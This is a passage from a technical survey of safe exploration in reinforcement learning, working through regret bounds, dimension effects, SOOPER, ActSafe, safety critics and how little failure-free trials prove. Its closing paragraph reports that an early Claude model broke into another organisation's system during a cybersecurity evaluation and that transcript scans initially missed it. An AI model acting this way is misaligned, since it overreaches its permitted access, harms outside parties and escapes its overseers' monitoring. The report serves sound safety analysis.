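In a run of a billion steps, the agent treats a state as familiar if it lies within 0.00003 of a suitable recorded case in one dimension, 0.15 in ten or 0.81 in a hundred. It therefore accepts weaker evidence as the number of dimensions grows, but still has to ask its mentor more often. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.15 fills less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ of a cube with sides of length 1, so covering the cube takes at least 60 million balls. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.81 fills only 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ of the cube. If the states were spread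 evenly through the cube, the agent would almost certainly never meet a familiar one and would have to ask at every step.

The abstaining agent has a different problem, because it acts whenever it meets an untested cell that touches its trusted ball. For a run of a billion steps in ten dimensions, the ball contains about 10²¹ cells. If the inputs fill the ball evenly, the agent will probably never meet the same cell twice, so it will act every time and never learn where to abstain.

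### What no learner can avoid

Slivkins proves that some of this growth is unavoidable for Lipschitz bandits, where the learner chooses from a continuous range of actions and similar actions have similar average rewards. The proof hides a small bump in the rewards:

1. Divide the actions into cells of width about ε. In d dimensions there are about ε^(−d) of them.
2. Let every action earn 1/2 on average, except in one cell, where the average rises smoothly to 1/2 + ε at the centre.
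3. The rewards are noisy, so the learner needs about 1/ε² tries to detect the bump in a cell. Trying one cell gives no information about the others, so finding the bump takes about ε^(−(d+2)) tries.
4. In a shorter run, the learner probably misses the bump and loses about ε on most steps. Setting T to ε^(−(d+2)) gives a loss of about T^(−1/(d+2)) per step.

Finding a bump of height 0.1 takes about 1,000 tries in one dimension and 10¹² in ten dimensions. A simple learner that only tries points on a grid achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve the exponent in the worst case.

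A similar construction works for an agent that can abstain. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each cell, whether acting there gains or loses about ε. The agent can't tell which until it has acted in that cell about 1/ε² times, and until then either acting or abstaining may be wrong. The power of T in Liaw and Plaut's bound is therefore unavoidable without further assumptions. Most of the logarithms come from letting the trusted ball grow with T. If all the inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the familiar point, the ball can stay fixed, and only one logarithm remains.

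This lower bound doesn't apply to the mentor model, because a mentor's answer immediately reveals the right action. Plaut and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound, so a better exponent may be possible. Their earlier algorithm achieves one for regret in one dimension.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty even when errors are recoverable. In *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, Long, Li and Wu (2026) assume Lipschitz dynamics and resets, and obtain a regret per episode that shrinks as K^(−1/(p+q+1)) over K episodes, where p is the covering dimension of the state-action space and q is that of the state space. For a robot arm with 12 state dimensions and six action dimensions, this factor is K^(−1/31), which is still 0.51 after a billion episodes.

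### Information gain

For Gaussian process methods such as SafeOpt, the corresponding measure is information gain, which depends on how closely the measured points are related. The gain from n measurements is

log det(I + G/ρ),

where ρ is the variance of the noise and G is a table of the kernel's values for every pair of measured points. With Gaussian noise, half of this quantity is the information that the measurements carry about the function.

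Suppose ρ is 0.01 and the kernel value of each point with itself is 1. A thousand measurements at a single point have a gain of log(1 + 1,000/0.01) ≈ 11.5, because the later ones add little, while a thousand at unrelated points have a gain of 1,000 × log(101) ≈ 4,600. A space with many dimensions can contain many nearly unrelated points, so the information capacity γₙ, the greatest possible gain from n measurements, grows faster with n in such a space.

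Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) determined, up to constant factors, how fast the maximum information gain γₙ grows with the number of measurements n in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*. For the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν controls the smoothness of the functions, γₙ grows as n^(d/(2ν+d)) in d dimensions. With ν = 5/2 and a billion measurements, n^(d/(2ν+d)) is about 32 in one dimension, a million in ten and 400 million in a hundred.

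The squared exponential kernel describes much smoother functions. Its gain grows as (log n)^(d+1)/(log log n)^d, which is eventually slower than any power of n. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) had already proved a slightly weaker limit and concluded that such smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality". That is true for large enough n, but for a billion measurements in ten dimensions with ρ = 1, the formula gives about 5 billion, although the gain can never exceed n/ρ, which is 1 billion.

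The information gain γₙ matters for safe exploration because, in the counting argument for SafeMDP, measurements must stop once nε² exceeds Cβₙγₙ. Janz and colleagues note that when the learner chooses measurements based on earlier results, the information gain also determines the width of the confidence intervals, and therefore βₙ. They add that this dependence is unavoidable in general. If βₙ grows in proportion to γₙ, the argument works only when γₙ² grows more slowly than n. For the Matérn kernel, this requires d to be less than 2ν. The table gives the resulting limits for ν = 5/2 and ε = 0.1, with all other constants set to 1.

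| Dimensions | Limit on the number of measurements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 or more | None |

*ActSafe* (2024) has a similar bound for safe reinforcement learning. After N more episodes, the model's remaining uncertainty along any policy in the current safe set is at most on the order of √(γ/N) times the width of the confidence intervals.

A smooth kernel doesn't always remove the exponential growth, because some bounds, such as the one in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, also grow with the number of reachable points. A grid with 10 points per dimension has a million points in six dimensions, regardless of the kernel.

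Assuming more smoothness slows the growth, but the smoothness has to increase with the dimension. To get the same rate in ten dimensions as ν = 5/2 gives in one, a designer has to assume ν = 25. Functions this smooth cannot describe a sudden edge, such as the top of a staircase.

### Why continuity matters less than dimension

Continuity alone doesn't cause the exponential growth. A line of length 1 contains infinitely many points, but 1/ε intervals of length ε cover it. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) studied a system with one continuous state variable and unknown linear dynamics. Their algorithm keeps the state within a safe region with high probability, and its regret grows only roughly as √T. They also proved that learning is faster than in the unconstrained problem whenever the safety limits affect the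 best controller.

Even a hundred continuous dimensions can be manageable if the safety rule has a simple form. For the linear rules of Sridharan and Yoo, with a seed of radius 1 and a δ of 1%, the bound on regret per round after a billion rounds is about 0.0008 in one dimension, 0.007 in ten and 0.07 in a hundred, ignoring constants. Without noise, 100 measurements in independent directions would fully determine a linear rule with 100 weights. A rule that is only Lipschitz can behave differently in every cell, so the learner has to check them all.

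Linear structure also helps when actions affect later states. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, assume that the designer can describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and that the probability of every next state is a weighted sum of them. The agent has to keep a safety score, averaged over possible episodes, above a limit. The designer supplies a safe policy with slack ξ. In each episode, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

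1. It scores actions by an optimistic estimate of reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of safety, and forms a policy that favours high scores.
2. It searches for a small λ whose policy still meets the limit under the pessimistic estimate, halving the range of candidates each time.
3. If even the largest λ fails, it runs the safe policy.

With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit. Over K episodes of H steps, with d features and a slack of ξ, its regret is at most of the order of √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, and it uses the safe policy in at most about d³H⁴/ξ² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 features, 10 steps and a slack of 1, that is 10 million episodes. The corresponding bound for a finite MDP, from Liu and colleagues, is 5 × 10⁴⁰ for a trillion states and five actions. The algorithm's computation doesn't depend on the number of states either, whereas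 the best earlier method for linear constrained problems needed computation that grew as K^H. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for limits on individual actions.

The guarantee requires features that are known in advance and describe the dynamics exactly, so it no longer holds if a robot's features omit the wetness of the floor. With 10 features, Kitamura and colleagues' regret bound becomes informative only after about 10¹¹ episodes, and with 100 features, only after about 10¹⁶.

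### Low intrinsic dimension

A machine with many state variables may visit only a small part of its state space. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the states an agent can reach during training lie on a surface whose dimension is at most proportional to the number of action dimensions, regardless of the number of state variables. They estimated the dimension of the visited states in four simulated control tasks, and the results agreed with the theorem.

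A surface of this kind would help an agent that asks a mentor. The number of states that can be more than ε from each other depends on the surface's dimension, so the designer could use that dimension to choose ε and the number of random checks. If a system with 100 state variables stayed on a six-dimensional surface, the factor after a billion steps would be 0.23 instead of 0.90.

But Tiwari and colleagues did not prove a safety guarantee. Their theorem assumes that each action has a single certain outcome and that the policy is a very wide two-layer neural network. The theorem also describes the surface only locally. A collision or a faulty motor could push a robot off the surface into states unlike any it has seen. An agent with a reliable distance test would then ask for help, but the smaller bound on the number of questions would no longer apply.

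The rewards can also have a simpler structure than the space. Slivkins describes the zooming algorithm, which tests actions more finely where rewards look high. Its regret depends on the zooming dimension, which measures how many cells it takes to cover the actions that fall short of the best by a given amount. If reward falls steadily with distance from a single peak, the zooming dimension is zero and regret grows as about √T. But the definition of zooming dimension contains a constant that is at least 60 billion in ten dimensions, so the bound is uninformative even after a billion steps. The algorithm also finds poor actions by trying them, so it is unsuitable if one of them might be fatal.

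### Learned representations

When nobody knows the relevant features or the surface, a neural network can try to learn them. Tiwari and colleagues replaced one layer in a standard learner's networks with one that learns a low-dimensional representation. This significantly increased reward in simulated control tasks with many degrees of freedom, but they did not count dangerous errors.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) searches for safe settings in a compressed space. It proves that the probabilistic safety guarantee also holds in the original space if the compression preserves distances and the kernel depends only on the difference between two points. Learned compressions preserve distances only approximately, but the probability of staying safe remained high in the paper's experiments.

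Suppose a safe setting has a margin of 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the agent can certify settings up to 0.15 away as safe. It correctly leaves out an unsafe setting 0.2 away. If the compression shrinks that distance to 0.1, the agent certifies the unsafe setting and may try it.

### Data collected in advance

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts, so that it would not need to cover the whole space with questions to the mentor. They expect this to improve the bounds significantly but leave the proof to future work.

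Recorded data alone can't remove the exponential growth. It takes at least 4 billion examples to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 so that every state lies within 0.1 of an example. The method is more promising if the agent mostly visits the same small region as the people who produced the data. For instance, a self-driving car could learn from recordings of ordinary traffic, but it would still have to ask for help in situations those drivers rarely met.

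## What deep reinforcement learning experiments show

Most of the bounds discussed so far guarantee little or nothing for a robot with a dozen state variables, yet such robots do learn using deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy, the model of the environment or both. A few of these systems come with a safety theorem, but each theorem covers an idealised algorithm, while the experiments test a practical approximation of it.

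### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts from a prior policy, which is a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent learns in episodes with resets, and the expected cost of each episode must stay within a budget d. SOOPER works as follows:

1. It trains a model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
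2. Before each action, it estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the agent took that action and then followed the prior policy. It adds a penalty for every uncertain prediction along the way.
3. It adds the cost that the episode has already incurred. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses.
4. Between episodes, the agent practises inside the model. A practice run ends as soon as the rule in step 3 would call the prior policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain.

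Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 units of wall contact per episode and is learning a shortcut through a narrow passage. The table ignores discounting.

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the passage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | New policy |
| Halfway through | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | Prior policy |
| Halfway through, 50 episodes later | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | New policy |

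The robot collects data on each visit, so the penalty shrinks and the new policy stays in control for longer. Ending the practice runs early encourages the agent to find routes that never trigger the switch to the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues removed early termination, the agent kept incurring high costs in two of the tasks, because its training did not account for the prior policy taking over.

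The safety proof depends on the size of the penalty. If the model's prediction is wrong by m and the environment's own noise has a standard deviation of σ, the true and predicted next states have overlapping distributions. The error can then change the expected future cost by at most about m/σ times the largest possible future cost. Adding up these errors along the path gives a penalty, per unit of model uncertainty, of

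C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ,

where C is essentially the largest cost per step, n is the number of state variables and β sets the width of the model's confidence intervals. With this penalty, the estimate in step 2 is never too low. Whenever the new policy acts, the agent can therefore still afford, on average, to hand over to the prior policy at the next step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every episode.

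The penalty is very large, at 5,940 per unit of uncertainty when γ = 0.99, C = 1, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and there are four state variables. An average uncertainty of 0.0001 over an effective horizon of 100 steps would add 59 to the estimated cost. With a budget of 25, the prior policy would therefore make every decision.

A second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes by the order of Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is the information gain discussed in the previous section. The theorem assumes that the best policy stays strictly below the budget, so the rule interrupts it less often as the penalty shrinks. For the Matérn kernel, the bound is sublinear only if the smoothness ν is more than three times the number of state and action variables. With ν = 5/2, it is not sublinear even in one dimension. The stated order also omits a constant that depends on how randomly the prior policy acts. For two controls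 that range from −1 to 1, with random variation of 0.1 in each, this constant exceeds 10¹⁷⁰.

### SOOPER's theorem and its experiments

The practical version of SOOPER keeps the switching rule but replaces much of what the proof relies on.

| What the theorems assume | What the experiments used |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals that contain the true dynamics everywhere, with probability 1 − δ | An ensemble of neural networks, with the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty |
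| A penalty calculated from known constants | A penalty weight that the researchers chose |
| A known norm bound and known Lipschitz constants | Neither |
| A prior policy that is safe under every plausible model and, from every state, costs no more than the best policy | A policy trained with randomised physics or on recorded data, with no proof that it was safe |
| Gaussian noise added to each state | Simulated physics, and a real car with delays in its controls and sensors |
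| A limit on the expected discounted cost | An average of undiscounted costs, usually over 128 runs |
| A reset after each episode | A reset after each episode |

An ensemble measures disagreement among its networks, which can be small even when all of them are wrong. Suppose five networks trained only on dry floors predict stopping distances of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres, a standard deviation of 0.014 metres. If the floor is wet and the true distance is 1.5 metres, β would have to be more than 35 for the interval to contain it. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's estimates reliable in practice and mention methods for recalibrating them. But recalibration typically makes the intervals correct for a chosen share of test data, and the theorem requires them to be correct in every state.

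In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under altered physics and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. The five tasks included a walking humanoid, a pole balanced on a cart and a race car, each run with five random seeds. In all five tasks, SOOPER's highest average cost at any point in training was within the budget. It also stayed within the budget when they disturbed every control by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without these disturbances.

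They then ran SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions of the whole training process, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the prior one. Five more repetitions, using a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, gave a similar result.

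A run within the budget can still include collisions. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump uses up little of the budget. The paper reports average costs, not the number of collisions, so it shows only that the averages stayed within the budget, which is a much weaker claim than no crashes. A guarantee against permanent harm would need progress on two problems that Wendl and colleagues name as open: limits on particular states, and learning from a single run without resets.

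### ActSafe's two versions

SOOPER's predecessor, *ActSafe*, separates exploration from earning reward. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy will take it through the most uncertain parts of the environment. As its model improves, it certifies more policies as safe. After those episodes, it looks for the certified policy with the highest reward. Its reward can be arbitrarily poor during the first phase. SOOPER addresses this weakness by pursuing reward and information together.

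The theorem assumes a known set of safe policies at the start, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and a known norm bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode. A new policy π joins the safe set if a safe policy π′ has enough slack to cover the difference between them. Over an episode of T steps with costs of at most 1, an average difference of x between their actions uses up to about

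T · (L_c x + T L_f x/σ)

of the slack, where L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the costs and the dynamics. The second term is much the larger, because a small change in one action may alter the whole remaining episode. With 100 steps, both constants equal to 1, a σ of 0.1 and a slack of 5, x can be at most 0.00005. If the controls range from −1 to 1, the agent would need about 40,000 such expansions to get from one end of the range to the other.

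The number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy grows as T⁶, where T is the number of steps per episode. For two state variables, 100 steps per episode and an acceptable shortfall of 1, the formula gives about 15 trillion episodes, even if the information gain and β are both set to 1 and the safe set does not expand.

In ten-episode experiments on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe modelled the dynamics with a Gaussian process, as the theorem requires, and incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs. The practical algorithm searches directly for a policy whose estimated worst-case cost is within the limit, rather than building the safe set by comparing policies. The paper describes this rule as more conservative. Of the three systems, ActSafe has the closest match between theorem and experiment, but the tasks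 are small.

For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks. Networks with random initial weights cannot identify a safe policy, so the agent starts with a warm-up period of 200,000 steps in which safety violations carry no penalty. The warm-up replaces the safe policies that the theorem assumes are known. *ActSafe* describes it as data collection in a controlled setting, and it provides less than 5% of the data. If a violation destroys the robot, the warm-up is the most dangerous part of the run.

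After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limits much less than the other methods on the Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot moves around hazards. It did not eliminate violations, and it exceeded the limit once across three harder tasks with rare rewards. The theorem guarantees no violations with high probability, but its assumptions did not hold in these experiments because they used an ensemble and a warm-up.

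### Conservative safety critics

An agent can also start without a safe policy and learn from failures. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes only a signal that indicates whether a catastrophic failure has happened. "Catastrophic" here means that the failure ends the episode. The agent is then reset, so it can fail many times.

A neural network called the safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Its training pushes the estimates up for actions that the current policy favours, relative to the actions in the recorded data. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if the estimated risk is at most

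(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the failure probability the designer will tolerate per episode. With a χ of 3%, a recent failure rate of 1% and a γ of 0.99, an action may carry an estimated risk of up to 0.02%. If the action fails the test, the agent draws again. After 100 failed draws, it takes the action with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above the limit. This always happens when the recent failure rate exceeds χ, unless the network outputs a negative probability, because the limit itself is then negative.

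The main theorem covers the policy after each update. With high probability, its chance of failure per episode is at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

Here κ limits how much an update can change the policy, ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the danger. The last term accounts for the new policy reaching different states from the old one, and the overestimate has to be large enough to cancel that term.

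The experiments set γ to 0.99 and κ to 0.01, which makes the last term 1,400ε. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give 2 as the only bound on ε available before an update, which makes the term 2,800. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate by 28, but the researchers cap its output at 1. The theorem therefore cannot certify these experiments in advance, however well the critic works.

Another theorem shows that if χ shrinks over time, total failures over T steps are at most on the order of √(SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The experiments kept χ fixed and used continuous states and actions, which make this limit infinite.

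Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two navigation tasks, two robot-arm tasks and one task with a walking four-legged robot. It reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. They show total failures only in plots, but acknowledge "quite a few failures" even with χ set to zero, and attribute most of these to errors in the untrained critic. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Even then, a 3% limit allows an expected 30 failures per 1,000 episodes.

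In the car navigation task, starting with 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe significantly reduced failures. The labels give the agent some of the knowledge that, in the theorem's setting, it has to learn by failing.

### Violations during training in other tests

The three papers test their own methods. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) independently compares seven established safe learning methods, but not SOOPER, ActSafe or safety critics. Each method trained on simulated robots for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, under an average cost limit of 25 per episode.

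The benchmark measures safety violations both during training and by the final policy, which can be safe even if many earlier policies were not. No method was best on every task, and Tomilin and colleagues describe learning safe policies from camera images as largely unsolved.

A robot can also meet the cost limit while taking many unsafe steps. In one task, a humanoid robot has to move without exceeding a speed limit, and each step above that speed adds a cost of 1. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a robot whose cost stays exactly at the cost limit throughout training breaks the speed limit 12.5 million times.

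Other recent results come from researchers testing their own methods:

- *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm designed to keep every policy safe during training. With 400 samples, none of the policies violated the constraint. With only 10, fewer than 0.4% did. A primal-dual method had significant violations in the same navigation problem.
- *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies filters that replace unsafe actions before the agent can take them. It proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the reward the agent can eventually earn. In the experiments, approximate filters greatly reduced violations during training and sometimes eliminated them.
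- *CAPSULE* (2026) uses an ensemble to correct risky actions. Over a million training steps and five seeds, it had substantially fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, but still some. These figures come from ten evaluation episodes after each update, so they don't directly count what happened while the agent was collecting its training data.

Together, these results are good evidence that model uncertainty estimates, fallback policies and filters make training safer. They are weaker evidence about very rare failures because the experiments ran a limited number of trials.

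### What failure-free trials prove

Suppose a robot has a fixed probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a run without failures would be surprising, so an observer can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

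| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A manufacturer would need about three million days without a fall to show that a cleaning robot falls on fewer than one day in a million. That is roughly 8,200 years for one robot or eight years for a fleet of 1,000. A single fall raises the upper limit on the daily fall rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the total number of days the robots have run, so the fleet would have to run for about 13 years in total.

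By this calculation, ActSafe's ten episodes without cost would leave open a failure rate of up to 26% per episode. Even that figure assumes a fixed policy, and a learning agent changes its policy between episodes. For a guarantee about the whole training process, one complete training run is one trial. If each of SOOPER's five runs on the real car had stayed within the budget, this would rule out only failure rates above 45% per run. Checking a δ of 1% in this way takes 299 successful runs.

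Averages can also hide rare failures. If a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, a batch of 128 episodes has a 28% chance of containing no crash.

Independence is often the hardest condition to meet. A thousand days of testing on a dry floor provide little evidence about failures on a wet one, and robots that share a faulty model will all fail in the same situation. The calculation also applies only to the test conditions. A simulator as fast as *CRAX* can produce three million short episodes, but these bound the failure rate only in the simulator, which may never include a wet floor.

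A theorem can support a claim about a one-in-a-million risk without three million trials, provided its assumptions hold. The experiments above cannot establish that those assumptions hold. A few hundred trials can expose a badly wrong model, but an error that matters once in a million episodes will almost certainly not appear in them.

### Harm that nobody notices

All these counts are also accurate only if someone observes every failure. If observers notice only a share q of failures, then n trials without a reported failure put an upper bound of about 3/(nq) on the true rate. For three million such trials, that bound is one in a million if q is 1 and one in 100,000 if q is 10%. If q is unknown, the trials don't establish a specific bound.

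The AI company Anthropic has reported failures of this kind. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic had already scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents, but that review missed a separate batch of affected transcripts. A learner relying on Anthropic's records would have received a damage signal of zero for the break-in until a wider scan found it.
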